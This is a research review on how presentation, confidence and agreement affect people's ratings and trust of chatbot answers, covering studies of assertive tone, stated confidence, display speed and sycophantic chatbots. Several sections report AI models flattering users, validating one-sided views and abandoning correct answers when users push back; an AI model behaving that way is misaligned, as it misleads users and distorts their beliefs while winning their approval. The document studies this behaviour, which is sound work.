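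### Comfort, respect and clarity as part of quality

The other defence of feeling is that it is part of quality, which doesn't depend on any of these correlations. Marc Hassenzahl, who studies how people experience technology, distinguishes between a product's pragmatic and hedonic quality. *Pragmatic quality* is how well the product seems to help people do something, such as make a phone call. *Hedonic quality* is how well it seems to meet personal needs, such as feeling competent or close to others. Both describe what users perceive, so a chatbot could score highly on pragmatic quality and still give wrong answers.

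How much a good feeling contributes to an answer's quality depends on the request. Someone who asks how to scale up a recipe mainly wants the right amounts. Someone who writes that their father has died, and that they felt nothing at the funeral, may mainly want to feel less alone. If the answer comforts them, it has given them much of what they wanted. Asking how they feel is a direct way to find out whether it did, just as a doctor asks whether a patient's pain has eased. Some users value validation from ChatGPT.

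Clarity and respect also have practical value. Readers can't use instructions they don't understand, even if every step is correct. Someone who asks a basic question about their tenancy and gets a sneering reply may stop reading before they reach the part they need.

Designers already count satisfaction as part of quality. Elangovan and colleagues cite the international standard for usability, which defines it as how far people can achieve their goals with "effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction". The three don't always go together. In one experiment they describe, people preferred a two-level menu to a one-level menu, though the one-level menu was much faster to use and led to fewer errors. Their preference alone doesn't show whether they mistakenly thought the two-level menu was faster, or knew it was slower and found it more pleasant anyway.

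Suppose researchers make a chatbot's answer warmer without changing its claims, and users rate its quality higher. Someone who attributes the rise to a halo effect would call it a bias, but someone who counts warmth as part of quality would say the answer improved. That second view can't justify a rise in perceived accuracy, because warmth doesn't make a claim any truer.

People may not want warmth in every setting either. A friendly tone made no clear difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but there the AI was giving a verdict on an imagined dispute. People in distress might have responded differently.

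### Comfort that depends on a false belief

An answer may give a user the comfort they wanted and still mislead them about the facts. Reber and Unkelbach discuss a woman at risk of heart disease who might be better off believing that she isn't, because worrying could raise her blood pressure. They use this example to distinguish a useful belief from one that a person has good reason to think true. Whether the belief is useful also depends on her circumstances, since it could kill her if she needs medication.

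Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her chest pains and it tells her they're only stress. She feels relieved and gives the answer a high rating. The rating accurately reflects her relief, but she probably also wanted to know whether to see a doctor, and the answer misled her about that. She doesn't know she was misled, so she can't take it into account in her rating.

Someone who counts comfort as part of quality can reply that an answer can comfort without saying anything false. The chatbot could have told the woman with chest pains that her symptoms were frightening and that a doctor should check them now. It could have told the bereaved person that many people feel numb at funerals, which is true and reassuring. Comfort and accuracy conflict only when the comfort depends on a false belief. One test is whether the user would still feel comforted after learning the truth. The woman would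 not, so her relief depended on believing the answer was accurate.

Some people, like those in *Personality over Precision*, may accept the risk of error for the sake of a human touch. But a user who accepts that 30 in 100 of the invented chatbot's answers will be wrong still can't tell whether the pleasant answer on the screen is one of them. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for someone who wants film recommendations, since the worst outcome is a dull evening, but it is much harder to justify for someone with chest pains.

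## Does presentation change how accurate an answer seems?

Presentation seems to matter, and the best evidence concerns how sure an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this early, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, and knew of no previous work on whether tone biases the people who assess language models. Later experiments varied an answer's length, its wording and how fast it appeared on screen. Few kept the substance exactly the same, and very few asked readers how they felt.

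### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added an instruction to all but the baseline requests, and the people rating the answers never saw it. In some requests, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. In others, they told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. In the rest, they asked for complex or simple language.

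One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of 1,500 answers. A second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. These last ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many errors the answers actually contained. They acknowledge that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased.

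The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, which suggests that people are less likely to notice a mistake when it is stated confidently.

But the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% at baseline, though the main analysis leaves refusals out. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers only partly solves this problem. Suppose crowdworkers miss half of all errors, whatever the tone. If 40% of assertive answers and 20% of cautious ones contain an error, crowdworkers will underestimate the error rate by 20 percentage points for assertive answers and 10 for cautious ones, even though tone didn't affect their ability to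 spot errors.

A more convincing result is that the researchers found factual errors less often in cautious answers than in baseline answers, while the crowdworkers found them more often. If the crowdworkers had only overlooked a constant share of errors, their count would have fallen too, so the uncertain tone probably made them suspect errors that weren't there.

The result for complexity was less clear. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but the crowdworkers counted about the same number in both. Simple wording may have hidden some errors, or the crowdworkers may not have been able to tell that the complex answers were more accurate.

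Hosking and colleagues also found something like a halo effect. They showed crowdworkers some answers that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and contradicting themselves more. Neither rating should depend on the request, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of it. A bad overall impression apparently lowered their accuracy ratings. That impression came from a real fault, though, and the researchers didn't ask whether the answers had also annoyed people.

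### Ease, confidence and liking

An assertive answer might seem more accurate for several largely unrelated reasons. One is that it may be easier to read, because it doesn't have "possibly" or "it could be argued" in every sentence. This ease of reading, called processing fluency, could affect belief even if the reader pays no attention to what such phrases mean.

The confidence an answer expresses is also information about how likely it is to be right. A reader who believes "I am sure" more than "I am not sure" is using that information, as they would with a plumber or a doctor. This may be a mistake if the model sounds sure whether or not it is likely to be right, but it doesn't require any feeling about the answer.

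Finally, the reader may like the assertive manner, or find the cautious one irritating, and rate the answer's accuracy accordingly. This affective route matters most for the claim that a good feeling replaces checking.

These explanations make different predictions. If ease is responsible, a clearer font or a more comfortable display should raise perceived accuracy even if the wording stays the same. If expressed confidence is responsible, readers should judge accuracy better when an answer's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If liking is responsible, the effect should depend on taste, and readers who dislike assertiveness should trust assertive answers less. The instructions that Hosking and colleagues used could have changed all three. They also found that assertiveness correlated at .68 with rated quality, but they point out that better answers may simply sound more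 assertive.

### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, came closer to isolating confidence. They showed 179 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and the rest saw trivia.

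Each answer had nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had only about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." No participant saw the same question twice.

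People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for long explanations compared with short ones was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. The factor was over 100 for short explanations compared with none, and for each step up in stated confidence.

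To measure discrimination, they used the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a participant gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w} I(C_i > C_j)$$

Here $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the probabilities the participant gave to correct answer $i$ and wrong answer $j$, and $I$ is 1 when $C_i > C_j$ and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how high the probabilities are overall, so someone who adds ten points to every one keeps the same score.

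Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell which were right. The average AUC, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the results were about four times as likely if explanations made no difference to this ability as if they did.

The answer never changed, but the model wrote a new explanation for each version, and the cautious explanations sometimes contained reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The answer is velocity, but the long, unsure explanation suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who trusted this explanation less may have been reacting to the bad physics as well as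 the tone. The nine-word versions don't have this problem because they differ only in stated confidence.

The effect of length is harder to interpret because a longer explanation gives readers more reasons, and it is reasonable to find an answer with reasons more believable. But the reasons didn't help these readers, who mostly lacked the knowledge to assess them. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

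The experiment can't show whether a long explanation makes people check less, because most of these readers couldn't check the answers. Participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions, and an AUC of 0.57 is already close to the chance level of 0.5, so it could not fall much.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined whether people judge accuracy better when an answer's wording reflects the model's confidence. Language models assign a probability to the answer they choose, which users don't normally see. In an earlier experiment, where 122 other people saw the models' ordinary explanations, this probability separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78), while people's estimates did little better than chance (about 0.59 to 0.60). The researchers then took from the nine-version experiment only the ratings where the wording matched the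 probability, with "not sure" when it was low and "sure" when it was high. In these ratings, people told correct answers from wrong ones better than the earlier group had with ordinary explanations.

This was a simulation based on existing ratings, and nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. But it suggests that people who respond to expressed confidence are following a reasonable rule, although the rule fails when a model sounds equally sure of everything.

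The study probably exaggerates how far people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time will look badly overconfident.

### The speed of text on a screen

The experiment that controlled content most tightly didn't ask about accuracy. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or business text with an AI tool. Participants read an opening passage and clicked a button, and a fixed continuation appeared. They saw ten passages, which the researchers randomly paired with five ways of displaying the text.

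Three displays showed the text in its normal order, at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute. The other two ran at 600 words per minute but revealed the characters from last to first or in random order. Participants answered the questions only after the whole text had appeared, so they could read the same words whichever display they saw.

The display slightly affected the perceived quality of the text, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average quality rating was 0.96 at the medium speed and 0.61 in random order, which some participants called painful to read. Average reading comfort changed much more, from 1.09 to −0.31. After setting aside what the type of writing explained, the display accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort and 2% of the variation in quality.

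The three normal-order displays are more relevant to real chatbots. Participants rated the medium speed higher than the fast one on comfort (1.09 against 0.85) and quality (0.96 against 0.82), but their liking for the tool didn't differ significantly (0.79 against 0.74). This hints that ease of reading affected perceived quality more than liking did, but the gaps are small, and the researchers didn't report testing whether comfort explained the change in quality.

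People may also have drawn conclusions from how fast the text appeared. One participant wrote that slow text creates "an illusion that the computer is using more power" and so leads people to assume the response is accurate. Others found the slow or medium displays more thoughtful, and one said the backwards and random displays looked like an error. A reader could make these guesses about how the system works without finding the text easier or more pleasant to read.

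Trustworthiness ratings also varied, from 0.85 at the medium speed to 0.39 in random order. But that question was about the tool, and the passages were fiction and business writing, with few facts to get wrong. The experiment shows that the way text is displayed can affect its perceived quality when the content stays the same. It is still unclear whether display can make a false claim seem more accurate. In the colour experiments, participants did judge the truth of trivia statements, and the effects were small and inconsistent.

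### Medical answers and repeated rewriting

Other experiments compare whole texts that differ in many ways at once. These texts are closer to what people read in daily life, but it is harder to tell which difference caused the result.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the others, which physicians labelled as high or low in accuracy. The published version appeared in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

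Participants couldn't effectively tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers, which physicians had marked down, about the same as the doctors'.

It is weak evidence about presentation, though, because the doctors and the AI wrote different answers, which varied in substance as well as length, tone and thoroughness. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually post on such forums voluntarily, and probably aim to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. Polish may have raised the ratings of the low-accuracy AI answers, or brevity may have lowered those of the doctors' answers. The ratings also suggest that readers had some sense of accuracy, because they rated only the accurate AI answers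 above the doctors' answers.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a language model pass on the important parts of a text 100 times, each time working only from the previous version. A last step rewrote the result for a human reader. About 200 people then read either the original or the rewritten versions of two short texts on artificial sweeteners and weight, one heavily hedged and the other very assertive.

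Readers gave the rewritten texts higher marks on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, rewritten | Assertive text, original | Assertive text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

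People found the rewritten texts more credible but were no keener to use sweeteners. For the hedged text, the intention to use them fell slightly, though this could be chance (p = .06). But people were more willing to share both texts. The difference may be because sharing a text takes much less effort than changing what you eat or drink. These are all stated intentions, and nobody observed what participants did afterwards.

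The results also suggest that more confidence doesn't always make text more believable. Repeated rewriting moved both hedged and assertive texts towards a moderate level of assertiveness, and both became more credible. Readers also thought the rewritten texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. The most extreme originals in the series claimed "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact", so it isn't surprising if readers find a calmer version easier to believe. People may respond best to an author who sounds confident, but not so confident that readers become suspicious.

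The rewriting process can also change a text's substance. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put a 195-word news article through the same process, it shrank to about 50 words and lost two thirds of the 26 details they tracked. Readers of the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the rewritten version. Readers also noticed that the rewritten version was less informative. The sweetener texts were much shorter, but rewriting could still have changed their claims as well as their style. A text may become more credible because the model has removed a claim that readers doubted.

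### Why p = .43 doesn't mean readers can't tell

Zhang and colleagues found that participants rated unlabelled fabricated texts as more factual than unlabelled true ones, with averages of 6.28 and 5.78 on a scale from 0 ("Completely Fabricated") to 10 ("Completely Factual"). This gap is easy to overinterpret because each of the 81 participants contributed only one rating to the two averages. Each participant rated three texts, but only one was unlabelled. Another appeared under a "Made with AI" banner, and the third appeared beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified.

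A p-value of .43 means that if readers really rated true and false texts the same on average, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 43% of such experiments. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the half-point gap and the p-value, runs from 1.7 points in favour of the false texts to 0.7 points in favour of the true ones. The result is therefore compatible with no difference, but readers might also have a modest ability to tell the texts apart that 81 ratings are too few to detect. To show that they can't, researchers would have to choose the smallest difference that would matter and collect enough ratings to rule out a difference that large.

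The difference in topics makes this harder still. Among the unlabelled texts, the true one was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, and different people read each. The silk text credited an emperor of a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty", but most people know so little about the history of silk that it may have seemed plausible, and the researchers had excluded anyone who claimed to be an expert. Readers may also be warier of a claim about quantum computing than of one about silk or matcha.

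The ratings under the "Made with AI" banner show how much this could matter, because there the topics swapped. The false text was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk or matcha. True texts averaged 6.70 and false ones 5.04. Suppose that readers rate true texts $T$ points higher than false ones, and silk and matcha texts $Q$ points higher than quantum texts, and that the banner affects true and false texts equally. Then

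$$T - Q = -0.50, \qquad T + Q = 1.66$$

which gives $T = 0.58$ and $Q = 1.08$. On these assumptions, readers could tell true from false a little, and the choice of topics hid it. The banner may not really work that way, and Zhang and colleagues think it acted as a warning, so this isn't an estimate of readers' true ability. It does show that the same averages fit readers who have some discrimination.

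### Which influence the evidence covers

The experiments differ in what they varied and what they asked:

| Study | What varied | Were the claims the same? | Did readers judge accuracy? | Did they report feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertive or cautious instructions | No | Yes, by marking errors | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stated confidence and length | Only with no explanation | Yes, as a probability | No |
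| Zhou and colleagues | Speed and order of display | Yes | No | Yes, comfort and liking |
| Shekar and colleagues | Doctor or AI as author | No | Yes, as validity | Only satisfaction, together with completeness |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Repeated AI rewriting | No | Only as credibility | Not for the sweetener texts |
| Zhang and colleagues | True or false text, and labels | No | Yes | No |

The evidence that presentation affects perceived accuracy is strongest for expressed confidence. People believe an answer more when it is worded more confidently, at least up to a point, and this holds even when they have almost no other information to judge it by. The evidence for ease of reading is weaker. A display that is comfortable to read slightly raises perceived quality, but researchers have not yet shown that it makes a chatbot's answers seem more accurate.

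Liking has the least support, mainly because hardly anyone measured it. Zhou and colleagues asked directly about comfort and liking but not about accuracy. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked about feelings in a separate test of personal social media posts. Repeated rewriting made the posts seem less genuine and left readers feeling less connected to the author. The same process had made the sweetener texts more credible, so a change that increases a text's credibility might reduce its emotional appeal. But the two tests used different kinds of text, and nobody rated the same text for both credibility and emotional appeal.

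None of these experiments shows that making people like an answer more makes them think it is more accurate. A suitable test would make some versions of an answer more enjoyable without making them sound more confident or easier to read, and ask the same readers how much they enjoyed the answer and how accurate they thought it was.

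## Do agreement and validation raise ratings and trust?

Three research groups have found that people rate a chatbot that takes their side more highly than one that challenges them. The conversations were about personal quarrels, divisive political issues and public policy. It is less clear whether people raise their ratings for agreement or lower them for disagreement, because most of the experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with one instructed to object.

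High ratings for agreement are also harder to interpret than high ratings for a confident tone or a comfortable display, because people may favour an answer that agrees with them either because it is pleasant to hear or because they think it is right.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the 804-person experiment with imagined disputes, they varied the AI's verdict and tone. In another, 801 people received only the neutral-sounding replies, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. In both experiments, participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they themselves had been and how willing they were to apologise or make changes.

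The remaining experiment used participants' real conflicts. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out those who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. The final 800 each discussed their conflict for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or opposed them.

This table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the AI took the participant's side. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

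| Rating | Imagined disputes, tone varied | Imagined disputes, stated author varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

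The published article reports increases of 9 to 15% for quality, 6 to 8% for performance trust, 6 to 9% for moral trust and 13% for the intention to return.

The AI's verdict changed people's views of the quarrel more than their views of the AI. In the live chats, for example, people felt about a point more in the right when the chatbot took their side, but rated its responses only about half a point higher. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

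People still thought the critical chatbot gave fairly good answers after eight rounds of responses critical of what they had done. If an increase of 0.46 points is about 9%, its responses must have averaged around 5 out of 7 for quality.

A high quality rating might also reflect help that the user received. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI immediately gives users emotional and esteem support. Someone who wanted that support could rate the response highly without misjudging its quality, even if, as the title suggests, their dealings with other people suffer later.

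### Friendliness and moral trust

The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If people took a pleasant feeling as a sign of truth, the verdict should have been more convincing when it was worded the way a close friend would say it. But Cheng and colleagues didn't ask how much people enjoyed the friendly version, and some may dislike phrases like "Hey there" from software.

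Tone did make a difference to moral trust. The increase of 0.61 points in the table probably applies only to the neutral-sounding replies, since that is how researchers usually set up this kind of regression. The article also reports an interaction of −0.57 between tone and agreement. On that reading, taking the user's side raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply sounded neutral, but by only

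$$0.61 - 0.57 = 0.04$$

points when it sounded like a friend. The percentages fit this reading. An increase of 0.45 points in the live chats was 9%, so an increase of 0.61 across all the imagined disputes should have been about 12%, but the researchers report 6%.

The interaction estimate of −0.57 for moral trust is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.14 to almost zero. The two versions of the study also report it differently. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives −0.63 for moral trust and reports −0.57, with the same interval, for the intention to return. Either estimate for moral trust would roughly cancel the 0.61.

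One explanation is that friendliness and agreement both make an AI seem kind, and the moral trust score partly measures warmth through items such as "considerate". A friendly critic may already seem considerate, so agreement would add less to the score. The performance trust score has no such items, and it rose too.

Trust scores were also a poor guide to influence, because participants trusted the AI less than a person but were still open to persuasion by it. When they thought a human had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and gave its author 1.09 points more moral trust. But this belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

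They didn't clearly see the supportive AI as biased, either. After the live chats, some participants described it as "objective" or "fair", and the preprint found no detectable difference in how often users of the two versions did so. But this measure relied on the words people happened to use, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more swayed by its support.

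### Validation, facts and political opinions

A supportive reply usually both approves of the user and gives reasons why the user is right. Cheng and colleagues found that the supportive replies in their study were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants may have felt more in the right because they enjoyed the approval or because they had heard only their own side of the argument.

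Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tried to separate the two in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and others with one instructed to question it. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

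People preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, and chose them when they could. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation about issues on which most people have had years to form a view.

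The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, split the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that cited facts and versions that didn't. For example, one chatbot might validate a supporter of gun control by citing favourable statistics, while another would only say that their concerns made sense. If enjoyment alone strengthens opinions, validation without facts should strengthen them as much as validation with facts.

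Rathje and colleagues conclude that validation drove people's enjoyment, while the one-sided presentation of facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain their attitudes were. When the chatbots cited facts, people with the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people with the disagreeable version. When the chatbots cited none, there was no significant difference.

This is some of the best evidence that a user's feelings about a conversation and the conversation's effect on their beliefs can have different causes. It also fits the results for quarrels, where the verdict and its arguments made people feel more in the right but the friendly tone didn't. Still, finding a significant difference with facts and none without them is weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing that the first difference is larger, because validation without facts may have had an effect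 too small to detect. People also already have firm views on abortion and gun control. Praise alone might do more to persuade someone who has just formed a guess about an unfamiliar subject.

The belief in question is also a political attitude, not a judgement of an answer's accuracy. Someone can think every statement in a conversation was true without changing their mind about guns. People may even have been reasoning fairly well. Suppose a policy has ten relevant facts, five on each side, and a chatbot mentions only the five that support the user's view. All five are true, and a user who takes them for a fair selection should become more confident in that view.

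People do seem to mistake a one-sided selection of evidence for a fair one. Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Here agreement did affect a judgement about how far to believe the source. This may be because participants enjoyed the conversation, or because a chatbot that agreed with their view of the evidence seemed to be describing it correctly.

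### One assistant with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared assistants that varied in degree. They gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions, which they call personas:

- The *objective* persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out errors directly and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. It was also meant to be respectful.
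- The *baseline* had no special instructions, so it behaved as the model normally does.
- The *soft-sycophantic* persona put agreement first and raised any concerns gently.
- The *hard-sycophantic* persona never told users they were wrong, and gave way if they objected.

The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. They measured how often each one validated users in social situations and how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question. They also tested accuracy by asking general knowledge questions neutrally. In a second accuracy test, they asked questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and then had a simulated user keep arguing for another answer.

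| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's assumptions | Accuracy, neutral questions | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The personas had about the same knowledge but differed in whether they kept a correct answer when a user disputed it. After such disputes, the hard-sycophantic persona almost always ended up with a wrong answer. The accuracy gap therefore comes from how the personas responded to mistaken users, so someone who asks a plain question and accepts the reply might never encounter it.

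In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each talked with one persona about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each conversation, they rated statements about the assistant on a five-point scale. The trust item was "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM" (large language model). This item is closer to perceived accuracy than anything in Cheng and colleagues' questionnaire.

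Participants rated the objective persona lower than all three others for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the baseline for trust. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26. The gaps are noticeable on a five-point scale, but most people still leaned towards agreeing that the objective persona was respectful and trustworthy.

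People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between personas. They became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. That might help explain the lower satisfaction, if people dislike feeling less sure. However, the evidence for an overall difference in lost confidence was borderline after Naveed and Fain allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

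The other study tested whether franker feedback is more useful. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the personas, which had instructions not to write any of the email. A different AI model, which was not told which persona had given the feedback, then graded the drafts from 0 to 5.

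The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between personas. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the objective persona's users scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline's (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Frank feedback therefore made little difference to the quality of these emails, but it did lead people to write more. They added about 15 words after feedback from the objective persona and 7 after feedback from the soft-sycophantic one.

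The emails were easy for most participants (64% described their English as advanced), so a flattering assistant may have had few problems to overlook. Someone asking for comments on a business plan or a legal argument would have more to lose from false praise.

### Accuracy and tone in the four personas

Naveed and Fain call their result an accuracy–approval gap because the persona that was most accurate under pressure received the lowest ratings. But they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The participants who rated the assistants discussed opinions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and never saw the TruthfulQA questions. The study therefore doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers to correct ones, or that they would mistake one for the other. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their results don't show what users would think of an assistant that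 corrected them on a matter of fact.

The personas differed in style as well as in how often they agreed. The researchers told the objective persona to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and admit uncertainty with phrases like "I am not certain, but...". They told the soft-sycophantic persona to be warm and express as little doubt as possible. Participants may have disliked the objective persona's opinions, its bluntness or its brevity, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone.

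The objective persona's lower trust score could be unrelated to agreement. Steyvers and colleagues found that people think an answer is less likely to be correct when it sounds less sure and when its explanation is shorter. Both could apply to the objective persona's answers, in which case some users trusted it less because those answers acknowledged uncertainty.

The experiments on quarrels varied the verdict and the tone separately. People rated critical replies lower than supportive ones even when both had the same style, so disagreement can lower ratings by itself. But the replies were all neutral or friendly rather than blunt, so these experiments can't show how much of the objective persona's lower rating came from its manner.

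### A flattery bonus or a disagreement penalty?

If people rate a flattering assistant above a critical one, the difference has two possible parts. Let $R$ be the average rating of each kind of assistant, including an ordinary one that neither flatters nor sets out to object. Then

$$R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{critical}} = (R_{\text{flattering}} - R_{\text{ordinary}}) + (R_{\text{ordinary}} - R_{\text{critical}})$$

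An experiment that compares only a flattering assistant with a critical one measures the combined effect of a bonus for flattery and a penalty for disagreement. It can't show whether the result arises because people like flattery, dislike criticism, or both.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments have this limitation, and the critical model in their live-chat experiment was severe. According to the preprint, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and told the supportive model to treat them as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) describes the critical model as "a more impartial model", but its verdict, like the supportive model's, was set before the user typed anything. The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was to blame, so some participants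 who thought the critical model was wrong about them were probably right.

The imagined disputes provide a fairer comparison. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the critical AI in those experiments as polite, and the AI's verdict matched the Reddit forum's. Agreement still raised ratings, by somewhat more than in the live chats, so the harshness of the live-chat critic can't be the whole explanation. However, these experiments also had no ordinary assistant for comparison.

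Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and gets only practical suggestions may well conclude that the AI saw nothing wrong with their behaviour, so a truly neutral reply is hard to write. This also suggests that the absence of criticism may be enough to make people feel supported, even without praise.

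Naveed and Fain did include an ordinary assistant, so their results can be split into the two parts. Subtracting their published differences from one another gives each persona's rating relative to the baseline:

| Rating (five-point scale) | Objective | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | −0.78 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

The objective persona lost more than half a point on both ratings, while the sycophantic personas gained almost nothing. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. Taken at face value, this means users rated the AI lower for disagreeing with them but not noticeably higher for flattering them.

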